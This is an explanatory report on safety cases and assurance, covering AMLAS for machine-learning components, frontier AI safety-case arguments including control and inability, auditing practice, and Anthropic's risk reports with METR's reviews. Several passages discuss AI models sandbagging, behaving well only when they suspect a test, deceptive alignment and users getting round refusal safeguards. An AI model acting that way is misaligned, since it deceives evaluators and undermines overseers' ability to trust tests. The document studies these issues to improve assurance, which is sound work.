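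Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias, late assurance and paperwork are common problems, and proposes a method in which engineers build the argument alongside the design and challenge it as they go. They write one level of the argument, showing how the system controls its hazards. Before writing the next level, they list significant reasons why the current one might be wrong and decide how to deal with each. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence, set requirements for how people operate the system, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use. People outside the project review the case at intervals, and engineers keep checking it against events once the system is in service.

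In Hawkins's example, the engineers for an infusion pump begin with three hazards, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Looking for challenges, they find that patients have had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, so they add a fourth hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. They also notice that patients might not follow the user's guide. Nobody can settle that during design, so the operators have to supply training records and audits later.

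Another challenge is that the design document may not match the pump as manufactured. Asking a similar question about the Nimrod to someone who had seen the bay could have exposed the missing fire suppression system. But the method requires the engineers to think of the right challenge and answer it honestly. A team convinced that its aircraft is "safe anyway" could list a few weak challenges, rebut them all and become more confident. Hawkins relies partly on outside reviewers to prevent this, so Leveson's doubt about reviewers remains. He has not yet tested whether the method reduces bias. The pump is an illustration, and he plans trials on more complex systems and with independent developers.

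His advice to start early doesn't help with a system already in use. For older aircraft, Kelly and McDermid advised against reconstructing the safety case that should have been written during development. They said engineers should start from how people operate the aircraft now, look for hazards, and decide which controls are inadequate. Haddon-Cave agreed, and adopted their suggestion to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe".

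### Evidence about arguments and evidence about accidents

The evidence is better on whether safety cases help people find and discuss hazards than on whether they reduce accidents. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of Britain's safety case regime. In the passages Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found good support for the view that the regime helped organisations identify and control hazards better. Some organisations had never thought about their operations so rigorously before preparing a safety case. Views were mixed on whether the regime improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

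These are mostly people's impressions, and companies that have paid for a safety case may want to believe it was useful. The £6 million that an offshore operator spent after finding unprotected pipework is stronger evidence, because the work changed the platform itself. But this is a single example, and a different kind of safety review might have found the same problem.

In a broader study published by NASA in 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners about whether assurance cases work. Habli and colleagues list seven claims from the study, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make responsibilities clearer. Supporters make these claims, and neither the interviews nor the literature tested them much. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of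 successful projects such as the Channel Tunnel little more than detailed anecdotes.

The review of bad reasoning by Greenwell and colleagues is more direct because it examined real safety arguments. It shows that outsiders can find faults in a written argument, which is one of the benefits supporters promise. But it did not compare these arguments with other forms of assurance, or measure whether the faults led to accidents. Research in health care has not answered these questions either. Sujan and colleagues asked whether hospitals and other providers should adopt safety cases, but they looked at practice in other industries, and they too noted the lack of empirical evaluation.

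Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from accident records whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose 200 oil platforms operate for ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident in any year. They would have two accidents on average, or one if safety cases halved the risk. But even without safety cases, there is about a 41% chance that the platforms would have one accident or none. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson notes that they don't correlate with major accidents, so they can't be used to measure the risk of one.

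Other difficulties would remain even with a larger sample. New regulations usually come with new inspectors, equipment and attitudes, so researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the safety case. A company is unlikely to pay for two complete forms of assurance on the same system just to compare them. Much of the relevant material is also confidential.

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, even though they work at York, where GSN began. They don't conclude that safety cases are useless. They compare the problem to judging face coverings during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had to use careful reasoning as well as experiments. But they reject the idea that safety cases could at worst do nothing. A safety case costs money that an organisation could have spent on other safety work, so it should be compared with what that money would otherwise have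 bought.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to test whether engineers understood the software's hazards better, then count the safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but reduce such events in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. Too much mathematical formality could cancel the benefit by making the argument harder to discuss.

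Such a study would be expensive, and they are unsure whether industry would fund it. Observing one project in its normal setting is more practical. It could show whether writing the case led the engineers to change the design, though probably not whether the change prevented an accident.

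## What must the argument show when the system is a trained model?

The engineers of an insulin pump can structure its safety case to follow its design. They start from a requirement, such as a maximum dose per hour, and specify the software that has to enforce it. They assign the check to one component, and a programmer writes the few lines of code that compare the dose with the limit. Each step supplies a claim for the argument, and a reviewer who doubts the top claim can trace it to those lines and read them. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, this approach depends on the system being predictable. The same input produces the same output, the engineers understand what each component does, and once they have checked the system against fixed requirements, the argument mostly holds until the design changes.

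The hospital's X-ray model is trained rather than programmed line by line. Its developers collect images that radiologists have labelled, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers until the model's rankings agree with the labels. The developers can print out all of these numbers, but they generally can't say which of them make the model rank a collapsed lung high. This also makes faults harder to fix. A programmer who finds that the pump exceeds its limit can correct the line responsible, whereas the X-ray model's developers may have to collect more images, train it again and check whether the fault is gone.

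Much of the specification is missing too. Radiologists can recognise an urgent image, but they couldn't write down rules complete enough for a programmer to implement, which is why the hospital wanted a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the difference between what people intend and the requirements they write down a "semantic gap". Developers often use the training data in place of the missing requirements. This works less well for rare cases, which are largely what a safety case is about.

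### AMLAS, a method for narrow models

Hawkins and Paterson's group at the University of York wrote AMLAS as a way to build a safety case despite this gap. It is intended mainly for models that are trained on labelled examples before they go into use. The method covers only the machine-learning component, so others must work out what the whole system has to do to be safe. It has six stages, and each ends with a GSN pattern that the developers fill in.

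| Stage | What the developers claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers assigned to it, in a defined setting | Descriptions of the system, the setting and the component's role |
| 2. Safety requirements | The measurable requirements for the model capture what the engineers meant | Expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing a model that meets these requirements | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the developers collected the data, and checks of each dataset |
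| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model in a suitable way | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers never saw | Independent test results, mathematical proofs, or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the finished system, and goes on meeting them in use | Tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios, and a log of the errors to expect |

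Engineers building a car that has to brake for pedestrians may require that, when it is 50 metres from a crossing, it identifies anyone on or near the crossing in the correct position. In the second stage, the developers turn this into measurable requirements. The model might have to place a pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose.

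A model that meets these requirements will still miss people, so the engineers have to show that the rest of the system compensates for those misses. They might have the car act on the majority result from several successive camera frames. If the model missed a pedestrian in 7% of frames at random, it would miss the same pedestrian in at least two frames out of three only about 1.4% of the time. But a dark coat that hides someone in one frame will probably hide them in the next, so the true figure would be higher.

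In the third stage, which has no real counterpart in a case for conventional software, developers have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Complete coverage soon becomes unmanageable. For a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A developer may well have no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The York group accept that most practical datasets will have such gaps, and require developers to explain why the gaps don't matter.

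Problems with accuracy and balance can be harder to see. In one study the group cite, a model's errors fell by 30% when researchers replaced three retinal specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication, so some of the apparent errors had been in the labels. Men made up 93.6% of the patients whose data was used to build a well-known model for detecting kidney failure, so its high overall accuracy was little evidence of how well it worked for women.

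For verification, a separate team tests the model on images that the developers haven't seen. Otherwise the developers could train the model to get those images right without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers look for hard cases and try to make the model fail. They can sometimes use mathematical proof as well, but the properties they can prove are often not the ones people care about. For example, a car maker can't learn how the model will perform in the rain from a proof that its answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06.

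### From the test to real use

A verification result describes how the model performs on the verification data. To apply it to patients, the hospital needs the sideclaim that the test images resemble those in use, which is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose the X-ray model gives a low rank to 1 in 10,000 urgent images from the scanner used in the test, but to 1 in 100 from the other scanner, which takes a tenth of the hospital's urgent images. Its overall error rate is then about 1 in 920, which breaks the limit of 1 in 1,000. The model would still have a 74% chance of getting through the 3,000-image test without an error. Testing it on ten times as many images from the first scanner would only make the hospital more confident that the model meets the limit, when it does not.

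AMLAS includes this sideclaim but leaves it undeveloped. Testers who don't use the real system must show that their test platform and conditions represent it well enough. AMLAS also requires a claim that the component continues to meet its requirements in service. For this, it describes the monitoring and fallbacks that the system's design should include, and refers readers to other guidance for the rest.

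A hospital can gather evidence from real patients before relying on a system for diagnosing eye disease. It can try the system for six months while clinicians make all the decisions, or run a new system in the background while the old one stays in charge. A car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight can measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk, but only because its designers anticipated darkness. A statistical comparison of incoming images with the training data may catch some of the differences that nobody anticipated.

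The most thorough outside trial of AMLAS avoids the step. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that the team built, including all 34 documents and datasets that AMLAS requires. The team believes this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. The safety case was large even though SMIRK runs in a simulator and the team deliberately kept the range of conditions very small.

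The SMIRK case shows that a team of outsiders can follow the method to the end, and it gives other researchers a complete example to criticise. But SMIRK runs in the same simulator that its builders used to test it, so they never had to argue that simulated pedestrians resemble real ones. Borg and colleagues do report one difficulty that would also arise with a real car, which is that simulated data were especially limited as negative examples (scenes in which the car should not brake). A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put into it, so it lacks many of the things on a real street that a model might mistake for a person.

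### Models without a defined use

AMLAS starts with a defined setting and a list of what the component must do there, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has neither. Millions of people may use the model for their own purposes, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), consider it virtually impossible to assess every way in which this could go wrong. People who write safety cases for such models have therefore mostly given up on showing that the model does its job properly, and instead argue that it won't cause a few chosen catastrophes.

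*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It sorts the possible safety arguments into four kinds and compares them to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond.

- An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The robber is an infant.
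- A control argument is that the model might be able to, but that monitoring and other restrictions prevent it. The robber is in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend. The robber doesn't steal.
- A deference argument is that an AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers has declared the model safe. The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.

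Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. They rate sixteen example arguments by how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be and how powerful a model they could cover. None gets the top rating on all three. An argument from trustworthiness, for instance, may fail because a rare input that no evaluator tried makes the model misbehave, or because the model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

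Buhl and colleagues adopt these four kinds and add other things an argument needs, including a precise scope and a safety standard. In their illustrative case, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. No operating record could support such a number, so it would have to come from judgement, with the difficulties of calculating confidence described earlier. The case also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and in the software they build around it. If users get more out of the model than the case allows for, the developer has to write a new one.

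### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

Inability arguments came first because developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities. People who relied on those tests were assuming some argument from a low score to safety. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote out that argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their claim is that releasing a certain model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Unlike Buhl and colleagues' example, it includes no number, because they think a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet deliver.

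The template divides attacks into novel and conventional ones. For novel attacks, the developer relies on the monitoring and quick response described earlier. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technically competent person without security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

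Evaluators can't test this on a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters, which a computer can check. Ideally, the evaluators also have beginners and apprentices attempt the exercises, to learn what score matches each level of skill. Then they test the model. If it can't raise a beginner's score to an apprentice's on either finding flaws or exploiting them, they conclude that this danger is small.

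That conclusion follows only if several sideclaims hold. Developers can't test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues advise them to test at least the "easiest" ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. That is reasonable if what is hard for people is also hard for models. But a model might be of little use to a beginner and still save an expert a week of work. Goemans and colleagues leave attacks that become more frequent or larger, but not more skilled, to later research.

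The exercises also have to predict success against real targets. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would, which would make the human scores unreliable. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice.

The hardest claim to establish is that the evaluators got the model to do its best. A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators asked in the wrong way. Evaluators are therefore supposed to give the model tools, improve their prompts and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of people solving similar tasks, until extra effort brings little improvement. Clymer and colleagues consider this kind of fine-tuning the best method available, but it may miss an ability if the model can solve the task in a way the examples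 don't show, or if there are too few examples. They say that researchers don't yet understand well when the method works.

The main protection against all these errors is a margin of safety. A developer who shows that the model fails at even much easier versions of the task doesn't need to know exactly how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

### When the model gains the ability

The margin of safety in an inability argument shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate these arguments as strong but give them the lowest mark for scalability, because a model that could do half of a large country's intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues also expected these arguments to stop holding eventually.

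In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The developer of such a model can no longer argue that it would be harmless without restrictions. The template has separate tests for finding flaws and for exploiting them, but a good result on one can't offset a dangerous result on the other without a new argument about how attackers combine the two skills.

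Sudden leaps in capability also make it harder to set a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers forecast a model's capabilities by extrapolating from earlier models. A developer who allows for six months of unexpected progress will have too small a margin if a new model is a year ahead of the trend.

To release such a model more widely, a developer has to show that its safeguards recognise dangerous requests and that users can't easily get round them. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues noted that people had so far found it easy to trick models into answering requests the models were trained to refuse. Years of low scores from earlier models don't show that safeguards work, so the developer has to start again with a different kind of evidence, at a point where a mistake would do more harm.

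### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. This doesn't show that they behave better as a result, but if they did, test results could be much weaker evidence of safety. For example, a model might misbehave on 1 in 100 occasions when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected none of 1,000 tests, it would almost certainly misbehave in at least one. If it suspected 95% of them, only 50 could reveal misbehavior, and it would have about a 60% chance of a perfect record.

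This resembles the hospital's problem with its two scanners, except that the hospital can test the other scanner. Here the two settings differ because one of them is a test, so running more tests of the same kind helps little. Evaluators need either tests that the model can't tell from real use or records of real use. The problem is the difference in how often the model suspects a test. If it suspected one equally often in ordinary use, it would presumably behave there much as it does for the evaluators.

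A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens trustworthiness arguments most, because they rest on observed behaviour. It weakens an inability argument only if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and relied mainly on fine-tuning to expose it. Buhl and colleagues expected that safety cases would increasingly need evidence from inside the model or from its training as models learned to adapt their behaviour to tests, but said that the methods for obtaining it were not yet mature enough to rely on.

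### Starting at release or at design

Feakins, Habli (a co-author of AMLAS) and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that most frontier safety cases start too late. They object that developers begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. They say an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the argument. If frontier developers adopt the name "safety case" but not the methods, the record of other industries is no reason to trust the result.

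Feakins and colleagues draw a GSN diagram of the argument they would prefer. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two of the many possible hazardous events. In the first, deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In the second, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers what the developers did during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

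In the weapons example, the developers might have proceeded as follows. Some of the dangerous knowledge comes from the training data, and there is too much data for them to find and remove all of that knowledge. So they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, they also train the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Someone at the company then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the company records the decision.

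A reviewer would learn more from such a record than from test scores alone. It could show, for instance, that the developers knew about an easy precaution and left it out. But it doesn't allow the step-by-step argument that can be made for conventional software. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker fan blade will be before anyone makes it, but developers who filter their training data find out how much ability the filtering removed mainly by testing the finished model. The argument about development therefore relies on the same tests as the argument about release.

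Frontier researchers give a similar reason for departing from older practice. Lee and colleagues emphasise that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so nobody can list them in a specification beforehand. Buhl and colleagues add that known methods of risk assessment are hard to apply to a system that has so many uses and whose workings nobody understands. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues describe developers who instead claim that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces, even though nobody may ever have certified the old system as safe.

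Goemans and colleagues consider a complete safety case for a frontier model infeasible for now, and instead offer templates for parts of one. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute say in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that such systems are safe.

These reasons explain why so much depends on tests of the finished model, but they don't justify leaving earlier decisions out of the case, and some of the frontier researchers agree. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the argument during development, so that developers notice missing safeguards while they can still add them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation but find the treatment brief.

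The older methods are also hard to apply to very large harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, a risk assessment would seem to treat the harm as infinite. They think the ALARP principle eases this problem. But ALARP weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and no precaution is too expensive if the harm is infinite. Somebody would still have to choose a finite value for the harm, or a probability low enough to tolerate.

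Ryan Greenblatt (2025) raises a separate doubt in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that if outsiders press for safety cases, developers will write bad ones and their employees will look less hard for signs of danger. He also doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to prompt strong action. He would rather companies publish reports that compile the evidence about catastrophic risk, though he thinks it plausible that developers should still try to write a safety case and include it in the report for others to criticise.

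Feakins and colleagues read Greenblatt as echoing their own criticism because, like him, they want developers to collect evidence about risk. But the resemblance is limited, since his worry is much the same as Leveson's about confirmation bias. Starting the argument at the design stage wouldn't remove that bias, and a team that has spent two years building the argument may be even less willing to see it fail.

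Clymer and colleagues had already proposed a remedy. Outside experts would write a "risk case" against the model, and the regulator would read it beside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. They want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, with public money if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. But the operator would still have written those risk cases about its own aircraft, so the ministry's decision is little evidence of what would happen if a second team, with no stake in the release, tried to prove the first one wrong.

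## What does an auditor do with an assurance case?

Auditing an assurance case is different from auditing against fixed criteria. With fixed criteria, the auditor compares the facts with a standard written beforehand. If a hospital must test its X-ray model on at least 1,000 images a year, the auditor finds the test records and counts the images. Two competent auditors should get the same answer. An assurance case is harder to audit because its author chose the claims as well as the evidence. The auditor has to judge whether these are the right claims, and can't do that by looking only at what the author supplied.

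An auditor counting test records mainly needs the records, staff who can explain them, and no financial reason to please the hospital. Someone reviewing an argument needs all of these, and should also have had no part in writing it, because people find it hard to attack an argument they helped to write. The reviewer also has to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, and be able to ask for evidence the author left out, such as incident reports and failed tests. Formal independence isn't enough, since the Nimrod's adviser had it and still signed off work without reading the reports.

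Insiders can still do useful reviews. SCSC says that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe. It suggests choosing colleagues who have not been closely involved in the case, or asking reviewers to imagine they are responsible for accepting it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have a standard vocabulary for how much work lies behind an opinion, and technology regulators have begun to borrow it. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of accounts, provides for two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company complied with a rule in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, often mainly asking questions and looking for figures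 that don't fit, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is weaker too: the auditor has found no reason to believe that the company broke the rule. (Someone who had barely looked could truthfully write the same, so the standard requires enough work to make the statement meaningful.)

Auditors often plan this work with a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

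Inherent risk is the chance that a breach happens. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. Suppose inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%. An auditor who wants an audit risk of 5% has to do enough testing to bring detection risk down to 25%. An auditor who will accept 12% can let detection risk rise to 60% and needs far fewer tests. In practice, auditors often judge all three in words rather than numbers.

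The 5% associated with reasonable assurance is a target for planning the auditor's work, so reasonable assurance doesn't mean the auditor is 95% sure that the system is safe. Doubling the number of tests strengthens the assurance without making the system any safer. The opinion also covers only whether the criteria are met. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that radiologists read every image within 24 hours, as hospital policy requires, even though a patient with a collapsed lung needs someone to look within minutes. A safe hospital can also fail the audit because it lost its records.

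### The staged review in the GSN standard

Part 2 of the GSN standard contains a procedure, first published by Kelly in 2007, for reviewing an argument. The procedure has four steps and an audit of the evidence. The standard orders the steps by difficulty, and each depends on the one before, so a reviewer who cannot complete a step should usually stop and send the case back.

An auditor first has to understand the argument. In many prose safety cases this takes so much digging that SCSC calls it "industrial archaeology", and reviewers comment on the presentation because they never reach the reasoning. A GSN diagram should make this step quick, but the reviewer still has to check that the boxes contain what they should, because even a well-drawn diagram can lack an argument.

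Next the reviewer looks for faults in the structure, such as circular reasoning, claims that nothing supports, test reports that support no particular claim, and fragments that don't connect to the rest. Software can do some of this checking. Third, the reviewer asks whether the author has written enough down. An argument can look weak just because the author skipped a stage that seemed obvious, so SCSC recommends asking for the missing strategy or definition before criticising anything.

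The fourth step, criticism, takes the most knowledge. SCSC lists six ways the support for a claim can fall short. The table applies them to the X-ray model.

| Test | What the reviewer asks | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support cover the whole claim? | All the test images came from one of the two scanners. |
| Dependency | Do separate lines of support share a weakness? | The same radiologists may have labelled the training images and the test images. |
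| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too broad to be useful? | A claim about weekday mornings would not justify using the model at night. |
| Directness | Is the evidence about the system, or only about how people built it? | A certificate for the developer's procedures does not show how well the model ranks images. |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about this system at all? | A test of version 0.9 may not apply to version 1.0. |
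| Robustness | How much could the evidence change before the claim fails? | One error in the 3,000 images would have cut the assessor's confidence from 95% to about 80%. |

SCSC advises reviewers to name the particular problem, since an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

A reviewer also has to think about facts that the author left out, which SCSC considers one of the hardest parts of the job because there is no natural place to stop. Such a fact can rebut a claim, as an old incident report would if the case states that a certain failure has never happened, or it can undercut a step. SCSC's example of undercutting is a driver doing 80 mph, who is apparently breaking the speed limit until someone points out that the road is private. A determined critic can always invent another private road, so SCSC asks reviewers to use some judgement and not to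 chase an "unattainable deductive argument". (Rushby, who wants deductive steps, would presumably tell the author to add that the road is public.)

The reviewer then audits the evidence by opening the documents to check that they exist and support the author's claims. If the author claims that engineers have closed every hazard in the log, the reviewer reads the log. Even a document that supports the claim may not deserve much trust. SCSC suggests asking how many mistakes it contains, whether competent people reviewed it, and whether anyone has checked the software that produced it.

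SCSC would like reviewers to start before the case is finished. Regulators rarely promise to accept anything at that stage, so the case's author hopes for what SCSC calls a "non-negative" response, meaning that the regulator has seen no serious flaw so far.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover machine-learning systems that change all the time, including recommenders, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees.

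The law requires auditors to be independent. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, may not do so in the 12 months afterwards, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions, whereas a company that invites a reviewer voluntarily can refuse access or decline to answer.

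Some of the obligations are close to fixed criteria. A very large platform must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can open an account and look for it. Others call for something much closer to an assurance case. The platform must identify the systemic risks its service creates, for example to elections or to children, and take measures against them that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor can't use a checklist to decide whether a change to a video feed meets that description, and has to review the platform's reasoning. The platform doesn't have to set out that reasoning in GSN or any similar form.

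Under the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, the auditor works to reasonable assurance and rates compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The report also gives an overall opinion on the same scale, which is negative if any individual conclusion is negative. If a platform had 60 obligations and a 98% chance of satisfying each, independently of the others, it would still have about a 70% chance of a negative opinion. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms, and readers should use the individual conclusions instead.

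The first group of platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and their first audit reports came out around the end of November 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Several reports in that round had a negative overall opinion even though the auditors found the platform compliant with most of what they tested. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which were among those outsiders most wanted to know about. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

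An audit opinion covers a past period, usually about a year, rather than the recommender in use when someone reads it. The platform may have run hundreds of versions in that time. Suppose a faulty update removes the profiling-free feed for nine days. An auditor who checks on 12 days chosen at random has about a 74% chance of missing the fault, and would have to check on more than 100 days to bring this below 5%. Auditors therefore also test the platform's controls, for example whether every update has to pass an automatic check that the feed is still there. This is sensible, but much of the evidence then concerns the reliability of the process for changing the recommender rather than the recommender's behaviour, which makes it weaker support by SCSC's test of directness.

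### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Nobody has published a complete safety case for a frontier AI model, but Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close. In the *Risk Report* published in August 2026, much of the section on misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, two of which have numbered subclaims. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is effectively a sideclaim, though it isn't labeled as one, because the other claims could all be true and the risk still high if Anthropic has overlooked a way for a model to do harm.

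Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Its four supporting subclaims concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each uses a weaker phrase than the claim, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together, which is SCSC's test of dependency. If Anthropic judged the earlier models with much the same methods as the current ones, a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could undermine the evidence from both. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

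The report covers February to July 2026 and runs to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights what changed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from AI automating research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. It also revised an older rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months. Finding that gap required checking the classifier, since a reviewer could have read the original argument many times without noticing it.

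METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed a series of these documents. In the first, a pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two 2025 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that assessment. METR had seen the text with and without redactions, and judged that Anthropic's deletions were justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also fairly favourable. METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

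METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in the report for February. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff used as evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that people are known to give poorly calibrated estimates in such surveys. It also criticises Anthropic for concentrating on AI taking over research completely, because AI could speed research up a great deal, and add to the risk, well before that. In SCSC's terms this is a failure of coverage. The review did lead Anthropic to plan revisions, which METR took into account in the updated version. But both documents covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time METR published in May, Anthropic had already given selected organisations the more capable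 Claude Mythos Preview.

The same question arose when METR had what it calls unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data on research, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

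In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR accepted the main conclusion, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It disputed Anthropic's account of how fast research was going, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading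 indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated the acceleration, because a reader would hardly guess from it that the company thought a factor above two was plausible. An auditor who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss the understatement.

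A companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's own estimate. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Readers can examine only one part of the evidence, an index combining many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

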